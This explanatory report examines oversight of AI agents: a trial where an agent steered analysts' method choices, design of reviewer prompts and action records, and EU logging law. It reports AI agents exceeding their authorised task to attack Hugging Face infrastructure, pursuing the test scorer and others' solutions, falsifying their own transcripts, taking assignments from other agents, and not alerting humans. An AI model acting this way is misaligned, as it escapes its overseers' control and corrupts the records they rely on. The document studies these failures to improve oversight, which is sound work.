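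Expertise didn't reliably help either. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI made a consistent difference. The trial had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, but older research gives the result some support. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible tumours. The six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software.

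### From the method to the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. With about 25 analysts in each group, the gap amounts to four or five people.

The main analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, found an effect of 17 points with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's side had no effect, about 7% of such trials would still show a result at least this strong. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports a p-value of 0.037 without the adjustment and says both values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. If so, they are weaker evidence than the same values from an ordinary two-tailed test. The trial does not establish whether the agent's argument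 about the recommendation made any difference.

By that stage, however, the earlier choices had shaped the numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but also raises costs, so that yield per unit of cost rises by only 2%. The service passes the board's threshold if the analyst measures yield per hectare, but fails if the analyst measures yield per unit of cost. An agent that persuades the analyst to use the measure that favours its preferred outcome therefore doesn't need to argue about the recommendation.

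The researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service from the coin flips for the four method choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This pattern would be expected if most analysts accepted the agent's methods and then drew the right conclusion from the results. However, the analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, so the link may be weaker than it looks.

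A reviewer who scrutinises only the last step of an agent's work can miss a problem in an earlier one. For example, a final request to delete ten files may follow logically from a definition of "unused" that the agent proposed an hour earlier and the user accepted without much thought.

### What the analysts said about their reasons

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. 77% repeated the agent's talking points in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the rest.

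Some overlap would occur without an agent, because there are only so many good reasons to measure yield per hectare. Someone who has to justify a method will also naturally give the reasons for it without saying where they came from. So these figures don't mean that the analysts were hiding anything, and they remembered most of their decisions accurately. But a reader of their answers would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed.

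People also give misleading accounts of their own decisions. In another study that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

Reviewers who are asked to record why they approved an action may repeat the agent's justification. If the agent writes "the table is a leftover copy" and the reviewer writes "approved, leftover copy", an auditor may count two sources for a claim that only the agent made. A note such as "approved, searched the code and found no use of the table" at least records what the reviewer did, so the auditor can repeat the search.

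A second reviewer is a weaker check if both reviewers read the same argument. Suppose five teams each choose between two equally good methods. If they choose independently, all five agree about 6% of the time. If each team works with an agent that favours the same option, and each follows it 86% of the time, all five pick that option 47% of the time (0.86⁵). Their agreement would look like strong support for the method, though it came mostly from one model's preference. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry about this in science and policy, including in AI safety research.

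### Influence and error

An analyst who accepted the agent's suggestion may have worked sensibly, because both options in every choice were reasonable and accepting the suggestion left time for something else. Most earlier research on over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) used questions with a correct answer. The choices in this trial had no correct answer, so it can measure how much the agent influenced the analysts but not whether that influence made their work worse.

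The agent may well have improved the work. Six of the 11 analysts who worked without it made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But the 11 had less experience on average and had chosen not to use the agent, so it didn't necessarily cause these differences.

The researchers also strengthened the agent's preferences so that they could measure an effect. An ordinary agent may mention both options or express only a mild preference, and would then probably have less influence. The trial used one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

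An agent's arguments may persuade someone reviewing a risky action more or less easily than someone doing an analysis with the agent. The reviewer knows the agent is asking for approval, which may put them on guard. But they may be easier to persuade because they have seconds instead of an hour, often know less about the problem than the agent does, and can usually approve with one key. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, most people approved dangerous commands that came with no argument, so inattention may weaken permission prompts more than persuasion does.

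In a July 2026 study described by TecnoAndroid, Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro asked 3,132 people difficult questions and let them answer "I don't know". When an AI system offered suggestions, all deliberately wrong, people said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the suggestions, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Because every suggestion was wrong, the study measures the harm from bad advice but can't show how often good advice would have helped.

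### When a reason helps the reviewer

Research on simpler AI advisers separates the effect of advice from the effect of explaining it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. Participants got advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that pointed to the answer. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further, because the explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

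An explanation with this effect makes the reviewer more lenient without making them better at telling good requests from bad ones. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests, of which 20 are unsound:

| What the reviewer gets | Sound requests refused | Unsound requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 98 of 980 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| A persuasive reason | 49 of 980 (5%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
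| A reason the reviewer can check, and does | 49 of 980 (5%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

As in the first section's example, a team that tracks only refusals would see no difference between the last two rows.

Fok and Weld (2023) reviewed the evidence in *In Search of Verifiability* and concluded that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI system's answer. On this view, a faithful description of how the system reached its answer may be useless. A route drawn through a maze is a good explanation even if the system found it by guesswork, because anyone can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall. Fok and Weld also argue that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

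Even when people can verify an answer, they may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI system suggested the way out of a maze and was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard to solve alone, explanations that made the suggestion easy to check reduced over-reliance. Explanations that took more effort to follow reduced it less. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they were paid more for right answers.

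Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the cost of checking against the benefit. In a simple version of that calculation, a check that always finds the problem is worth making if

chance that the request is harmful × loss if it goes ahead > cost of the check

In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 actions were harmful, a chance of 0.2%. At that rate, a three-minute check is worthwhile only if a harmful action would take more than 25 hours to repair. If the agent's reason cuts the check to 20 seconds, the threshold falls to just under three hours. A reviewer who approves small changes without looking may therefore be acting rationally. This reasoning fails when the reviewer spends the time checking but someone else bears the loss.

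Data from real use are consistent with people rationing their attention. In an Anthropic analysis covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let all actions run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every action and started watching for the ones that look wrong. But users who work this way depend heavily on the agent's own account of its work to notice problems. The analysis also doesn't show how many of the interruptions were justified.

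The time it takes to check agents' work is also likely to become more important. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports figures from inside Anthropic, where agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. A company in that position has a strong incentive to speed up approvals, and a persuasive reason speeds them up as much as a checkable one does.

### Turning an argument into a pointer

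Suppose a user asks an agent to get the nightly backup of a billing system to finish in under an hour. The agent finds a large table in the database and asks permission to delete it, with this invented justification:

"`orders_copy` is a leftover that nothing uses any more. Removing it is routine, and it's the quickest way to get the backup under an hour, as you asked."

The sentence about the backup is true, and it makes the whole request sound authorised. The reviewer can't easily check the rest, because the agent doesn't say how it knows that nothing uses the table. The same request could point to the evidence instead:

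| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete the table `orders_copy` from the live billing database |
| User's instruction | "Get the nightly backup under an hour" (third message); no message mentions this table |
| Uses found in the code | `reports/yearly.py`, line 40, reads the table |
| Uses found in the query log | None in the 30 days that the log covers |
| Way to undo it | Sunday's backup contains the table; nobody has tested restoring it |
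| Not checked | Whether anyone reads the table from a spreadsheet |

A reviewer who opens line 40 learns in under a minute that the yearly report needs the table. The justification would have been false, and the agent might have discovered this itself while filling in the form.

An agent that has to point to evidence can still choose which evidence to use. "The query log shows no use of this table in the last 30 days" is true and easy to verify, and it would reassure most people, but a report that runs once a year wouldn't appear in that log. An agent that made the best honest case for deletion, like the agents in Anthropic's trial, could have cited the log and left out the code. The harness can prevent this by fixing the fields in advance and running the searches itself, so that the line from `yearly.py` appears whether or not it supports the agent's case.

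The form also takes longer to read than two sentences, and a reviewer who receives 50 forms a day will soon skim them. It makes sense for actions that are hard to undo. For other actions, the harness could run the same searches and show the reviewer only the results that count against the action.

Evidence can't settle some questions, such as whether a cooperative should measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost. For these, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent present the case for both options, or ask for the expert's view before giving its own. Every analyst in the trial had an agent that argued for one side, so it doesn't show whether hearing both would have helped. It does give some reason to doubt that asking first is enough, since 60% of those who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. Asking first would at least leave a record when an expert changed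 position after the agent's argument, which the expert's own explanation probably wouldn't mention.

Turner, who writes about data analysis, would instruct the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to know how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each make 16 analyses, which an agent could run in little more time than one. It might report (again with invented results) that the gain is above 4% in all eight analyses that measure yield per hectare, and below 3% in seven of the eight that measure yield per unit of cost. The analyst can rerun any of them. The analyst can see from these results that the other three choices hardly matter and that the recommendation depends on what the cooperative means by productivity. The analyst can then ask the board what it means, since the analyses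 don't settle which measure is right.

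## Action records for review after the event

Someone who reviews an agent's work afterwards doesn't have to approve anything, but can learn only what the records preserved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to infer the agents' goals from the records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

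### Working out a motive from 1,300 transcripts

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions, their results and the agent's raw chain of thought. They also had 1.2 million entries, amounting to more than 70,000 messages and files, from a message board the agents had set up without permission. The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They checked this method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

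The investigators visited OpenAI three times. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. To test how complete the set was, they picked messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack, and OpenAI later estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied nearly every transcript that mentioned the board. With these, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact tool call that wrote them, and six of the other seven to an agent. They discovered only on the last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

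Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the model GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It read the whole set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. It explained each relevant entry and rated it from 1 to 5. A second agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, then wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

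To study motive, they had agents tag the reasons in the transcripts of 100 attackers that had joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason found in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the program that scored the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
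| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software it was being tested on | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two tags, so the counts can't show which reason mattered more. When the analysis agent chose one primary motive for each attacker, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding how the scorer worked. OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

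The investigators are not very confident in these figures. They had no time to check the tags carefully, and they found the two main motives hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's transcript for either reason. The 100 agents also all joined in the same hour, when they were probably reading many of the same messages, so they were not a random sample of the roughly 700 attackers.

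There is stronger evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts they checked for this, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. Across the whole set, three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents in this incident were keen to falsify their recorded actions, but a search found none that had shaped their chain of thought to fool the scorer. Their reasoning could still have left out a real motive. The investigators couldn't check this by rerunning the agents with one fact changed, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model used by about 95% of them, even from its own researchers.

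GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the transcripts, was another source of error. Its analysis often reflected the point of view of the agent it was describing. When one attacker gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that this method would fail completely if the models really were conspiring. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but concede they might have missed some.

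### What Codex exports in everyday use

Companies also need records for much smaller questions, such as why a developer's computer has just deleted 400 files. In *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI explains that ordinary security logs show that a program started, a file changed or a connection was attempted, but leave staff to guess what the agent or its user intended. Codex can therefore export its own events to a company's central log:

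- the user's prompts
- decisions to approve or refuse a tool call
- the results of tool calls
- use of outside tools through MCP, a standard way to connect them to an agent
- network connections that the harness allowed or blocked

At OpenAI, a review starts when security software on a computer reports that Codex has done something unusual. An AI triage agent then looks up the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any network decision. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something to escalate.

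Suppose the alert is that Codex deleted 400 files from a shared folder. These invented logs would lead to different decisions:

| What the Codex log contains | Decision |
|---|---|
| The user wrote "delete the 2024 exports", and all 400 files are exports from 2024 | Expected |
| The user wrote the same, but the agent's search pattern also matched 60 files from 2025 | Harmless mistake, if someone can restore the 60 files |
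| The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the page contained an instruction to empty the folder | Escalate |

The security software would raise the same alert in each case. The user's prompt and the tool results are enough to tell the cases apart, without any explanation from the agent. OpenAI's list of exported events includes neither the agent's hidden reasoning nor its justifications, though the list isn't exhaustive. OpenAI doesn't report how often the triage agent's analysis is right.

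The same logs are also useful when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI counts how often the sandbox blocks an action or prompts for approval, and uses these counts to find settings that need adjusting.

### The fields of an action record

An event log stores the prompt, the approval and the result as separate entries. A reviewer could work faster if one record held everything about a risky action. In the earlier example of old branches, the plan required the agent to stop if a branch had new commits. Suppose a colleague adds two commits to `invoice-pdf` at 10:05 and the agent deletes the branch anyway. The record might look like this:

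| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07 | System |
| User's instruction | "Delete `fix-login`, `invoice-pdf` and `tax-2024` on the server" (message 4) | System, which copies it from the conversation |
| Authority relied on | Message 4, which names `invoice-pdf` | Agent; the system confirms that the message contains the name |
| Declaration | "All commits on `invoice-pdf` are in `main`, so deleting it loses nothing." | Agent |
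| Exact action | `git push origin --delete invoice-pdf` | Agent writes the command; the system records what it ran |
| Observed effects | The server removed the branch. Its last commit was `9c41e7a`. Two of its commits are in no other branch. | System |
| Reviewer's decision | Allowed at 10:42:05 because the user named the branch | Reviewer |
| Departure from plan | The plan says to stop if a target has new commits, and this one had two | System |

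The system's fields show that the agent lost two commits while doing what the user had asked. The agent's declaration conflicts with the observed effects, but it gives the reviewer a claim to check against earlier records. If they show that the agent compared the branch with `main` at 09:00, the claim was true then and the agent's mistake was failing to check again. If the agent never made the comparison, it invented the claim, which is more worrying because it may do the same elsewhere. Without the declaration, the reviewer wouldn't know whether the agent had considered the commits.

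The authority field would have helped in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have treated assignments from other agents as instructions, and an analysis agent had to read the agents' reasoning to find the 25 that cited such an assignment. If each record had identified the message the agent relied on, a program could have listed every action based on a message from another agent. An agent could still cite a genuine user message that didn't permit the action, as in the experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues.

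A program can fill in the last field only if the plan is specific enough to compare with the action. If the plan is vague, the system should leave the field blank, because an entry of "no departure" would be misleading.

A field that the system writes can also be wrong. In at least 96 of the transcripts METR reviewed, or about 7%, the agent had tampered with the software that handled its tool calls, so the transcript contained false results. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests, though they can't rule out subtler cases. Some agents also edited logs on their own machines, but this didn't affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded them separately.

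The record of observed effects should therefore come from a computer the agent doesn't control. In the example, it should come from the server that holds the branches, since the agent could have altered the output on the developer's laptop. The finished record should be stored where the agent can't write, as EPISTEME's journal is.

### Whether EU law requires reasons

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore probably covered, but being able to do damage doesn't by itself make a code-editing agent high-risk under the Act.

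Article 12 says that such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- monitoring the system after it goes on the market
- monitoring how it operates in the hands of the organisation that uses it

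The article requires more detailed logs from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These logs must record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

The law requires a record of events but doesn't mention reasons. Even its detailed minimum covers who verified a match but not why they accepted it. If the law applied to the branch example, a log of the prompt, the command, its effects and the approval would probably be enough, and the agent's declaration would be optional.

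One could argue for a stricter reading of Article 12, since a log that leaves out purpose may not help anyone identify a risk. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which those logs don't capture. That would support recording the authority the agent relied on and how the reviewer reached a decision, but it is weaker support for recording a free-text justification, which may be false. Article 12 itself lists no such fields, so the argument rests on what its purposes imply.

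Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use, including by overriding them. It doesn't require the system to justify each action.

Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change this. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, according to aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*. Six months may be too short for some mistakes. If an agent deletes a database table that only a yearly report uses, the report could fail after the log is gone.

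None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them days before the first deadline. A table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the duties that moved:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
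| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The costs of keeping records

Storing text is cheap. The investigators say only that METR's 1,300 transcripts often had many millions of tokens. If each had five million, at four characters a token, the whole set would take up 26 gigabytes. Keeping it for six months would cost about $3, at an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte a month. By comparison, the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse the records.

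Records of observed effects can take up much more space than text. A harness that copied a large database before every change would soon fill its storage, so it makes sense to keep only the differences, or to keep full copies only for irreversible actions.

Logs can also include secrets. If an agent prints a configuration file while debugging, the tool result may show the database password, and exporting that result to a central log lets many more people read the password. One agent in the Hugging Face incident noticed a private key in some logs and urged the other agents to contain the problem.

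The harness could replace each password or key with a label before exporting the record, always using the same label for the same secret. A reviewer could then see that a token from one file appeared in a command sent to another machine, without learning the token itself. But automatic filters look for familiar patterns, so they will miss some secrets. Credentials that expire within hours limit the damage from those leaks.

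Logging prompts is a privacy risk because users paste in customer records, medical details and complaints about colleagues. Codex has a separate setting for logging them, so a company can leave them out. If it does, its reviewers can't check whether the user authorised an action, which is often what they most need to know. Keeping only the sentence the agent cites as its authority would expose less, but it would let the agent choose the evidence. The record might contain "clean up the old branches" and omit a later message saying to leave the release branches alone. It is safer to keep the whole conversation for a limited time and let staff open it only to investigate an alert.

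Companies have secrets to protect, which makes outside review harder. OpenAI let METR's investigators quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning and removed other details from their report. The investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. But an outsider who doubts the figures on motive can't check them against the transcripts.

Reading the records is the largest burden. At 250 words a minute, one transcript of five million tokens would take a person about 250 hours, and all 1,300 would take more than 150 years of full-time work. Shorter records help, but reading 10,000 of them at a minute each would still take 167 hours.

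A program can compare the fields to choose which records reviewers should read first, such as those where the effects contradict the declaration, the agent departed from the plan, or no user message supports the action. In an invented example, this selects 100 of the 10,000 records, which take less than two hours to read and include 10 of the 20 harmful actions. The other 10 are among the remaining 9,900 records, where every field looks consistent.

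A reviewer who read 200 more of those records at random would have about an 18% chance of finding even one of the missing 10. Random samples are better for finding common problems. METR's investigators needed only 15 messages about the attack to discover that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.
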